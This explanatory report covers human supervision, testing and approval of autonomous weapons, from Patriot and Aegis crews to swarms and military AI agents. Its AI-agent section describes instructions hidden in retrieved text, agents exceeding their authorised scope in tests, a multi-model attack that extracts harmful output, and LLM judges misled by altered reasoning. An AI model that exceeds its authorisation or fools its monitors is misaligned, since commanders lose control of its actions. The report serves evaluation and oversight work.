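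### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. Because Patriot and Aegis can do nearly the same things without human input, Kahn and colleagues use them to show that an organisation can encourage or discourage this bias.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode, on or off | Separate sets of rules that the crew can activate singly or together |
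| Usual practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 guidance | Several sailors can identify an object manually even when the system is in an automatic mode |
| Training | Rote drills and quick reactions | Warnings that equipment may fail |
| Known failure | Crews trusted wrong tracks | A crew misread correct data |

The Navy's approach gives people more opportunities to notice a mistake, but the comparison underplays a weakness in it. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that identification equipment may malfunction. It then tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if they are short of time and cannot get the correct response. A Tornado with a failed transponder might have fared no better under that rule.

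The comparison also cannot show which approach is safer. A warship has a larger crew than a Patriot battery, and the Army made automatic engagement the default partly because ballistic missiles leave so little time. Each service has had too few mistaken shootdowns for anyone to calculate a meaningful error rate. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that buyers learn little about supervision from the equipment alone. They also need to know the default mode, the crew's training and what the crew must do when information is missing.

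### Experiments on attention

After the shootdowns, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists had studied the problem since the Second World War, when radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed signals. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

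Rare errors are also easier to miss than common ones, even when people haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. Someone supervising a weapon that rarely makes errors has the same difficulty.

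Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people monitor automation less closely when its reliability is constant. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught only about a third of its failures. When it alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. A supervisor who performs well while a weapon's software is new and full of faults may therefore perform worse after the software improves.

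### Experiments on machine advice

In the largest military-style experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave nine thousand adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft with hidden features was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds. In most of them, participants answered first, then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training".

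Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may make people more willing to follow it. People who did badly in the practice rounds also changed their answers more often on AI advice, with a rate of over 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores.

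The figure of 23 per cent understates the influence of the advice. If the advice was right half the time, it contradicted people in about half the rounds, however skilled they were. If they changed their answers only when it contradicted them, they did so in nearly half of those rounds. Some of these changes were reasonable, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and the measure counts changes to the right answer as well as to the wrong one.

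Future officers seem to do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This is encouraging, but as the researchers acknowledge, it does not show that military training made the difference. The public had taken the survey at least two years earlier, before many people had used an AI chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers who typically spent 12 minutes on a survey, in conditions very different from the end of a night shift under missile attack.

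A medical trial from 2025 is less reassuring. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already taken a course on using AI. Some received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases, and the others received advice with no deliberate errors. Doctors who saw the errors scored about 73 per cent for their diagnoses, compared with 85 per cent for the others. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had expertise relevant to every case.

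### The errors that remain

Suppose that 1 per cent of a weapon's choices are wrong and the supervisor stops 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 per cent of all choices are wrong attacks that go ahead. Out of 1,000 choices, the weapon makes ten mistakes and two get through. (The figures in this sum are invented.)

Suppose the mistakes also look right on the supervisor's screen, like the Tornado shown with a missile symbol, and the supervisor stops only 20 per cent of them. Then 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8 per cent remain. The weapon, the supervisor and the stop button are the same in both cases. A supplier who tests the supervisor with obvious mistakes will report the first result, even if the second is closer to what happens in combat.

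Better software can make the outcome worse if the supervisor becomes less attentive. For example, if a weapon has an error rate of 1 per cent and its supervisor stops 80 per cent of the mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors is 0.2 per cent. If an upgrade halves the weapon's error rate to 0.5 per cent, but the supervisor relaxes and stops only 40 per cent of the mistakes, the uncorrected rate rises to 0.3 per cent. Evaluators have to test the weapon and the supervisor together after each upgrade, because a test of the software alone would show an improvement.

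A second supervisor helps more if they have a separate source of information, such as another radar or a list of friendly flights. If two people each stop 80 per cent of mistakes independently, an error rate of 1 per cent falls to 0.04 per cent. But if both look at the same wrong symbol, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second may stop none. If 0.8 per cent remains after the first check, a second person who stops 20 per cent of those mistakes reduces the rate to 0.64 per cent. One with a separate source who can stop 80 per cent reduces it to 0.16 per cent.

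The Vincennes had many people in its control room, but they heard each other's reports, so a false report could spread among them. The frigate USS Sides tracked the same airliner with its own equipment, and its captain, David Carlson, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such outside assessment, because their battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived.

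An explanation from the software does not count as independent information either. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians an AI model's advice on the cause of patients' breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. An inspector should therefore ask where each item on the supervisor's screen comes from. If the image, the label and the explanation all depend on one camera, dust on its lens can spoil all three.

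### Which remedies work

Seeing an automated system fail during training makes people check its advice more, but may not prevent mistakes. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but the researchers warned that this might not be enough to stop people from following wrong advice. Professional experience does not always help either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites evidence that inexperienced radiologists followed an AI system's recommendations more readily than experienced ones. It also cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

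Giving each supervisor fewer weapons helps if the supervisor is overloaded, but it does not help them catch a mistake that looks right. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how well people could redirect cruise missiles in flight, and reported in 2007 that performance held up with 8 or 12 missiles but fell with 16. The missiles flew themselves to known targets, so the limit would probably be much lower for weapons that raise doubtful alerts.

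Designers can also make supervisors record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several similar designs with 199 people who planned healthier meals with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI's advice simply came with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also answered first, and many still changed their answers, so the software should not invite supervisors to do so without a new reason. Recording a judgement first takes time. A loitering weapon can circle while its supervisor decides, but a missile-defence crew usually cannot wait.

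Of the four, exercises with planted errors have the strongest case, because they both train supervisors and measure how well they perform. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Exercises for weapon supervisors belong in a simulator or on a weapon with a physical lock that prevents firing, because a supervisor who misses a planted error on a live weapon would approve a real attack.

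Evaluators can also use planted errors to estimate the share of the weapon's errors that a crew stops, which is needed for the calculation above. If a crew stops 40 out of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 66 to 90. The estimate is useful only if the planted errors are as convincing as real ones. Evaluators should copy them from the weapon's own test failures, such as a fuel tanker that the software labelled a launcher with high confidence, and keep the crew from knowing when they will appear.

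### More errors, or someone to blame

Critics argue that supervisors can add mistakes. Suppose that the crew in the earlier calculation can also order attacks that the software would not make, and wrongly order three in the time the weapon makes 1,000 choices. If they stop 80 per cent of the weapon's ten mistakes, the total is 2 + 3 = 5, half as many as without them. If they stop only 20 per cent, the total is 8 + 3 = 11, one more than the weapon would make alone. The objection is strongest where people can start attacks as well as stop them, as on the Vincennes. A supervisor who can only refuse attacks cannot cause a wrong one, although a wrong refusal may let a real missile through.

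Others suspect that the supervisor is there mainly to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Hawley observed that developers and users could claim to meet the American requirement for "positive human control" with little more than someone sitting at the console. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittle and opaque software is a problem of design rather than of operators, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces some military accidents to projects that let operators comment only in the final tests, when it is too late to redesign a confusing display, and blaming the operator afterwards does not fix the display.

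*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the main reason to keep even a fallible supervisor. A person who must approve each attack can halt a failing weapon, whereas a weapon without a supervisor might go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A supervisor who usually misses the first mistake may still recognise a pattern by the third. This is a good reason to have a supervisor, but it does not justify loosening the weapon's other limits on the assumption that the supervisor will catch the resulting errors.

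*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) treats meaningful control as a combination of understanding, the ability to intervene and responsibility that others can trace. On that view, it is fair to hold supervisors responsible only for what they could understand and change. The tactical director in 2003 could have stopped the interceptor in flight, but apparently did not realise that readying the launchers would fire it, and the screen falsely showed a ballistic missile.

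## Swarms, opposing systems and AI agents

Two machines that each follow a simple, predictable rule can together produce a result that is hard to foresee from either rule alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that two armies each place an automatic gun on their side of a river. Gun A answers any burst of fire with 1.5 times as many bullets, and gun B answers with 0.8 times as many. Gun A fires 10 bullets at a flock of birds. B replies with 8, A with 12, B with about 10 and A with about 14. If each reply takes two seconds, gun A is firing bursts of about 62 bullets after 40 seconds, and the two guns have fired more than 500 in total. The supervisor in the earlier time budget needed 38 seconds to respond to a single alert, which would be too late to prevent most of these shots.

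Neither gun has malfunctioned. The firing grows if the product of the two factors is greater than 1. Here it is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so each exchange is 20 per cent larger than the last, even though B always returns less fire than it receives. If B's factor were 0.6, the product would be 0.9 and the firing would die away. A's designers don't know B's rule, so they can't work out beforehand which will happen. If they tested their gun only against an opponent with a factor of 0.6, they would see no sign that the firing could grow.

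Something similar happened on Amazon in 2011, when the biologist Michael Eisen watched the price of a textbook about flies climb to more than 23 million dollars. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times a rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 0.998 times the first seller's. Both prices rose by about 27 per cent with each round of updates, until a person noticed.

### Damage before anyone can act

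Scharre based an argument about autonomous weapons on problems of this kind. It starts from "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. Damage potential depends on how large the weapon's warheads are, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes. Scharre compares four weapons for attacking radars that could all use the same sensor and software, so the same fault could make any of them mistake a civilian signal for an enemy radar.

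| Weapon | Who or what selects the radar | Likely result of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | A person, before launch | One wrong strike, after which the crew can stop firing |
| Harpy, a loitering weapon that flies for more than two and a half hours | Software | One wrong strike per weapon, and the crew may be unable to recall those in the air |
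| A reusable drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | Software proposes, a person approves | One missile may go astray, but the operator can refuse further attacks |
| A reusable drone that needs no approval (hypothetical) | Software | Wrong strikes until the missiles run out |

The comparison covers one weapon of each kind, but armies buy weapons in large numbers, and Scharre shares IDA's concern that identical copies may fail together. Eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the line, even though its location was well known. If 50 autonomous drones carry four missiles each, a shared fault could cause up to 200 wrong strikes, even if the fault is very unlikely.

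Scharre then discusses tightly coupled systems, in which a failure in one part spreads to the next faster than people can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several automatic safety systems and the operators responded within 13 seconds of the first fault. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that one vital valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

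### The flash crash of 2010

Scharre's main example of competing machines is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises how an investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the share prices of large American companies. The program set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

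That rule is easy to understand, but its effect depended on other traders' programs. Much of the volume that afternoon came from fast trading programs that passed the same contracts back and forth, although high volume often means that many people want to buy. To simplify, suppose that each contract the investor's program sells changes hands m times within a minute, and that there is no other trading. A sale of 1,000 contracts then creates a volume of 1,000m, and the program sells 0.09 × 1,000m contracts in the next minute. If m is more than about 11, the program speeds up in response to its own sales. Its designers could not predict this from the 9 per cent figure alone, because m depended on other traders.

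The cause of the crash remains in dispute. Drum (2010), a columnist, noted that the regulators' staff blamed one firm's clumsy attempt to hedge its investments, not market manipulation. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and an official at one of the two regulators said the trader's conduct was at least significantly responsible for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Scharre concludes more cautiously that automated trading at least made the crash worse. If investigators with complete trading records needed years and still disagreed, an army is unlikely to be able to explain a clash between its own weapons and an enemy's secret software while it is happening.

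### What stops, spacing and small numbers can contain

The crash is also the best evidence for the opposing view, that simple limits can contain such failures. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and slides that SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month trace the start of the rebound to this pause. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the investor's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose. The program therefore sold more than half of its contracts around and after the pause, under the same rule, but did not restart the crash because the pause had changed the conditions around it.

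Regulators extended the idea to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that new rules in June halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. These circuit breakers limit sudden swings but do not prevent them. Scharre notes that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

Markets are easier to contain than battles for two reasons. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but a missile strike cannot be undone. A stock exchange can also halt all trading at once, whereas in war, as Scharre puts it, there is no arbiter to call "time out".

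An army can still break the loop alone by building stops into its own weapons. If gun A may fire no more than 12 bullets at a time without a person's approval, gun B never replies with more than about 10, and the exchange cannot grow. However, if the other side is attacking and fires 36 bullets for every 12, gun A's side could lose the fight because of the limit. The limit therefore suits an accidental exchange at a quiet border better than an assault. Escalation also matters most at a quiet border, since Scharre warns that an armed autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis could in effect make the decision to start a war.

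Launching weapons in small, spaced groups reduces the damage from faults that copies share. Suppose a commander has 40 identical loitering weapons, and there is a 5 per cent chance that conditions that day trigger a hidden fault that makes them all strike the wrong object. If the commander launches all 40 together, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the worst case is 40. If the commander launches them in groups of five, checking what each group hit and stopping if it hit the wrong objects, the expected number is 0.25 and the worst case is five. This works only if the commander finds out quickly what each group hit. It also slows the attack and warns the enemy.

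Requiring a person's approval for each attack has a similar effect. Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Its software marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and an operator still confirms each target.

The two views are closer than they first appear. Scharre accepts that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings. The risks are harder to manage when weapons must react to an enemy's weapons within seconds, which leaves no time for a pause.

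### Supervising a swarm

A swarm is a group of drones or robots that coordinate to carry out a shared task. Its supervisor cannot control each one separately. A standard estimate in robotics is that one person can manage about T/t + 1 robots, where T is the time a robot can work alone and t is the time it then needs a person's attention. The supervisor in the time budget spent 31 seconds on each alert. If each drone can work alone for five minutes, that supervisor can manage 300/31 + 1, or about 10 drones. For the supervisor to manage 100, each drone must work alone for 99 × 31 seconds, or about 51 minutes, which leaves it unsupervised for most of its mission.

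Supervisors therefore direct the group's task. In one method, a person marks areas of interest on a touch-sensitive tablet. Each drone then plans its own path so that the swarm divides its time between the areas in the proportions the person chose. If one block of houses is marked as twice as important as another, the drones spend about twice as long there. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes this method and reports field tests in OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in towns. The researchers argue that the method spares the operator from managing individual robots, but they had not yet measured how much mental effort it saved.

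The most direct evidence on how many robots one person can command comes from the last OFFSET field exercise. Julie Adams and colleagues reported in 2023 that one commander completed missions with a swarm of 100 ground and air robots, though the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. The exercise took place at a training site, without real attacks, and it did not show that the commander could have caught a wrong attack by an individual robot.

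Saying that one person can run a swarm can also be misleading, because it may leave out supporting staff. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work into five roles. The swarm commander set objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm. Others operated it, monitored the robots' condition, managed safety and logistics, or worked in the field. A buyer told that one person can run 100 drones should ask how many others were working nearby. Researchers are still studying how an operator's workload changes when the number of robots varies, as in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026).

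A person can approve a swarm's task without settling how it may find its targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. American policy treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person selected the specific group of targets, but it does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for the tanks one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere within about 314 square kilometres, more than 60 times the five-square-kilometre envelope in the earlier examples. The swarm would have to search for them, although the person approved an attack on tanks in a known place.

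Strike limits also have to apply to the whole swarm. If each of 50 drones is allowed to strike twice, the swarm could strike 100 times. A shared limit of 10 strikes requires the drones to communicate each strike to the others. If jamming cuts communication between two halves of the swarm, each half could strike 10 times, for a total of 20. A safer design assigns one strike each to 10 of the drones before launch and limits the other 40 to searching, but a drone allowed to strike may be far away when another finds the target.

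Testers cannot learn how a large swarm behaves by testing a small one, because a large swarm has far more pairs of drones that can get in each other's way or pass on each other's errors. Ten drones form 45 pairs, while 100 drones form 4,950.

### Why AI agents are hard to test

The interactions are even harder to specify when the parts exchange ordinary language. An AI agent, in the current sense, is a language model with tools, a memory and a program that lets it work through many steps towards a goal. Armed forces are buying agents for command and control (planning, directing and coordinating forces). In August 2026, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing test methods suit such systems. It collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified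 eight assumptions, in four groups, that the methods make about the system being tested. It concluded that agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It puts together new actions as it works |
| | They can specify its inputs in advance | It chooses its own sources, and text it finds may contain instructions |
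| | The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | It may gain tools or helper agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated tests are independent samples of one stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can change its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| | Its objective stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
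| Composability | The tested parts are a guide to the whole | Agents send each other text that no specification covers |
| Supervisability | A person has the understanding, authority and time to step in | It is opaque, changes over time and delegates work quickly |

A small chance of error at each step adds up over a long plan. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 30-step plan without an error only about 55 per cent of the time (0.98^30). In practice the errors are not independent, because a mistake in step 3 becomes part of the information for step 4.

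Composability raises the same problem as the two guns. Richard and colleagues imagine three agents that separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance for one operation. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans make conflicting assumptions about where the troops will be and when, so the fault appears only when someone combines them. They also cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with less than 3 per cent of harmful requests, but an attacker who used both together obtained harmful output 43 per cent of the time.

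The review's reasoning is strongest for problems that follow from an agent's design. For example, an agent that remembers last week's operation is no longer quite the system that testers examined a month ago. How much this matters in practice is less clear. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred most of the difficulties without testing any agents, and that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of them. The review concerns command and control and excludes rule-based systems and older kinds of machine learning, so it does not assess a ship's gun or a drone with an image recogniser. It also does not assess how well people can supervise agents, because that evidence would have to come from studies of human operators.

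### Claims that testers can still support

The results of the usual tests no longer support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for battle management". Richard and colleagues argue that testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature.

One claim is that an AI agent can be trusted in a single defined role, such as recommending moves for supply units in one region with six named databases. Developers of driverless cars set similar limits by road type, weather and speed, but an enemy makes this harder in war.

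Testers can also judge the agent's whole sequence of steps instead of only its final answer. An agent might recommend the right move after reading a file it had no permission to open, and it would still pass a test of the answer alone. Because checking every step by hand is slow, developers often use another language model as the judge. This is risky. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

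Another claim is that a runtime monitor, a separate program, blocks certain actions, such as sending an order without a commander's authorisation. This is probably the most dependable of the four, because nobody has to predict what the agent will try. Such a monitor is needed because AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in tests that developers disclosed in 2026. However, it can enforce only precise rules, and most of what a commander means by a sensible plan can't be written that way.

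Finally, testers can measure how much the agent's behaviour varies when they run the same task many times from the same starting memory. Without it, they cannot tell an improvement from chance variation. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The measured range applies only to that starting memory, so some evidence must come from monitoring the agent in service, and approvals need an expiry date.

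### Anthropic and the Pentagon on reliability

Whether language models are reliable enough for weapons became a public dispute in February 2026. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, which wanted to use them without the company's restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the proposed terms, saying they did almost nothing to prevent Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

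In its statement, Anthropic called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But it objected that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

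Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it was asking to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

In their statements, neither side claimed that a language model could now safely select and attack targets. They disagreed about whether a supplier's contract or the government's own rules should prevent it. Neither gave an error rate, a task or a set of conditions, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the models are "not reliable enough" as they could a test result. The review gives Anthropic's caution some support, because the evidence needed to show that such a system is reliable is hard to get with current methods. But the review did not examine weapons and does not show how often a particular model would fail in one.

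### Agent Network

In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use AI agents to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. In a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgement would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. An unnamed official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", which would mean that Agent Network is not an autonomous weapon.

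The same report described a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April. The revised doctrine describes possible future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. This does not contradict the official, who was describing present systems, but the official's assurance may not hold for later versions.

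Even an agent that never selects a target can influence which targets people select. If agents reduce 400 possible targets to three options, the commander chooses among those three and doesn't see whether the agents wrongly discarded any of the other 397. According to Just Security, American definitions of autonomy focus on the individual weapon and do not clearly cover agents that plan and recommend. A reviewer who examined only the missile would find an ordinary guided weapon and a human decision, and would miss the agents' influence on that decision.

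Reviewers can check whether that decision is more than a formality. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject an agent's recommendations, and why. An approval rate close to 100 per cent could mean the recommendations are very good or that operators have stopped checking them. Planted errors, like those in the exercises for weapon supervisors, would help reviewers tell which.

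## Deciding whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable

Once the limits, tests and supervision are in place, an official must approve the weapon for use or refuse it. The official, who usually did none of this work, receives a test report, a software proof, the results of supervision trials and a legal opinion, whose writers may never have worked together. None of these documents establishes whether the weapon may search a particular area at a particular time. An assurance case, which is a structured argument linking claims about safety to the evidence for them, is meant to establish this.

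### How an assurance case works

The case starts with one main claim, which must be precise enough that evidence could prove it wrong, such as "On a mission within this envelope, the chance that the weapon attacks a civilian truck is at most 2 per cent". "The weapon is safe" is too vague. The writers break the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, attach evidence to each, and explain why the evidence supports that claim. Three thousand trials without a false match support a claim about false matches only if the trials resembled the mission, and that resemblance needs evidence too.

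An assurance case can turn into mere paperwork. In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had an assurance case for safety, known as a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open", and nobody made sure they were closed.

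Each remaining unknown needs a named person who must investigate it by a set date and can suspend the approval in the meantime. If that person changes jobs, they should hand the question to a named successor. The written case for approval should also include any evidence against each of its claims. If it includes none, the writers may have decided on the conclusion before weighing the evidence.

### A sketch for the launcher search

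Suppose that the weapon that hunts for a mobile missile launcher may search 5 square kilometres for 30 minutes and strike once. In the earlier example, it examined 20 civilian trucks in that time. Engineers have since tightened the target profile. (All the figures are invented.) Four claims might support the main one:

| Claim | Evidence | Owner | The approval lapses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon meets at most 20 civilian trucks | A traffic count by a drone | The mission's intelligence officer | The count is over two hours old at launch, or observers report heavier traffic |
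| It mistakes at most 1 truck in 1,000 for a launcher | 2,995 independent trials without a false match, in similar light and dust | The test director | Anyone changes the recogniser or camera, or the weather falls outside the tested range |
| It cannot strike outside the area, after 30 minutes or more than once | A proof of each check, and the largest navigation drift in tests | The chief software engineer | A flight drifts further than the margin allows |
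| The supervisor can stop it until its final dive | Timed stop commands under jamming | The unit's commander | The crew has not practised within the past month |

The first two claims give the main figure of about 2 per cent (1 − 0.999^20). They apply to the mission only if the third holds, because a weapon that strayed would meet other trucks. The supervision in the fourth claim makes the mission safer, but the calculation excludes it because nobody has measured how many wrong choices this supervisor would catch.

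A reviewer can find the weakest claim by changing the figures one at a time. If the drone missed half the trucks, so that there are 40, the risk rises to about 4 per cent. If unexpected dust raises the false-match rate to 5 per cent, the risk rises to 64 per cent. A reviewer with one day should therefore spend most of it on the false-match rate, and especially on whether the test conditions matched the mission.

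The table does not cover some unknowns. For example, fuel tankers in this region may look more like the launcher than any truck in the tests did. The test director could be responsible for checking this by running the recogniser on 300 local trucks before the first mission. The check could expose a serious problem, since a local false-match rate of 5 per cent would almost certainly produce at least one false match. But even if there were no false matches, the rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, so the check could not confirm the figure of 1 in 1,000.

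Even with a sound assurance case, an approver must still decide whether a 2 per cent risk of attacking a civilian truck is acceptable. The approver might accept it for one mission against a launcher that is about to fire on a city, but refuse it for daily patrols. The risk also accumulates, so over 100 such missions the weapon would attack two civilian trucks on average, with about an 87 per cent chance of at least one such attack. The approval should therefore cap the number of missions as well as the risk of each.

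### When an approval should end

An approval can end on a date, after a number of missions or when something important changes. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the most important changes as those to the algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. If any of these changes enough to put the weapon outside its approval, senior officials must review it again. Smaller changes may need only new tests, and an assurance case helps to identify which.

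**Software.** A correction to the strike counter calls for new tests of that function, while a retrained recogniser makes the 2,995 clean trials void.

Even if nobody changes the software, a new camera means the recogniser receives different images, as it did in the Air Force trial of 2021. Testers therefore have to repeat the recognition trials with the new camera.

Moving the weapon from farmland to a port makes the traffic count useless and weakens the recognition evidence, but does not affect the proof of the boundary check. The service needs a new traffic count and a sample of local vehicles.

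A change in the enemy's tactics is the hardest to notice because engineers don't record it in a change request. If the enemy starts hiding its launchers under civilian tarpaulins, the first sign may be that the weapon finds fewer launchers, which looks like a problem with effectiveness rather than safety. Approvers can therefore require a new review whenever the rate at which the weapon finds targets falls sharply, before anyone broadens the target profile.

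An approval with expiry conditions is worth little if nobody checks whether those conditions have been met. Before a weapon is fielded, the directive requires a monitoring regime to identify changes in the environment, the data and the way crews use the weapon, but actual practice may be weaker. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, of officials from ten military AI projects. Officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, however, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

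Small updates can also add up to a very different weapon, even if each one seems too minor for a new review. The directive guards against this by using the version that officials approved as the baseline, so a reviewer should not accept a comparison with last month's version.

The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct bad behaviour. However, each quick correction creates a version that nobody has fully tested. One compromise is to allow urgent updates that narrow the written limits, for example by setting a smaller area or a higher confidence threshold, but not updates that widen the limits or retrain the recogniser.

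Expiry conditions may leave a unit without its weapon in the middle of a campaign. Commanders will press for a quick renewal, and if the approver renews without new evidence, the expiry date has no practical effect.

### The legal review

International law separately requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews. Under the directive, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding.

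Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. The answers for a rifle hardly depend on where it is used, because a soldier aims each shot, but the answers for the launcher hunter depend heavily on location. At the original 1 per cent rate, the chance of a false match in the 5-square-kilometre area was about 10 per cent in open country but 63 per cent near the town. A lawyer therefore cannot judge whether the weapon's effects will be indiscriminate by examining the weapon alone.

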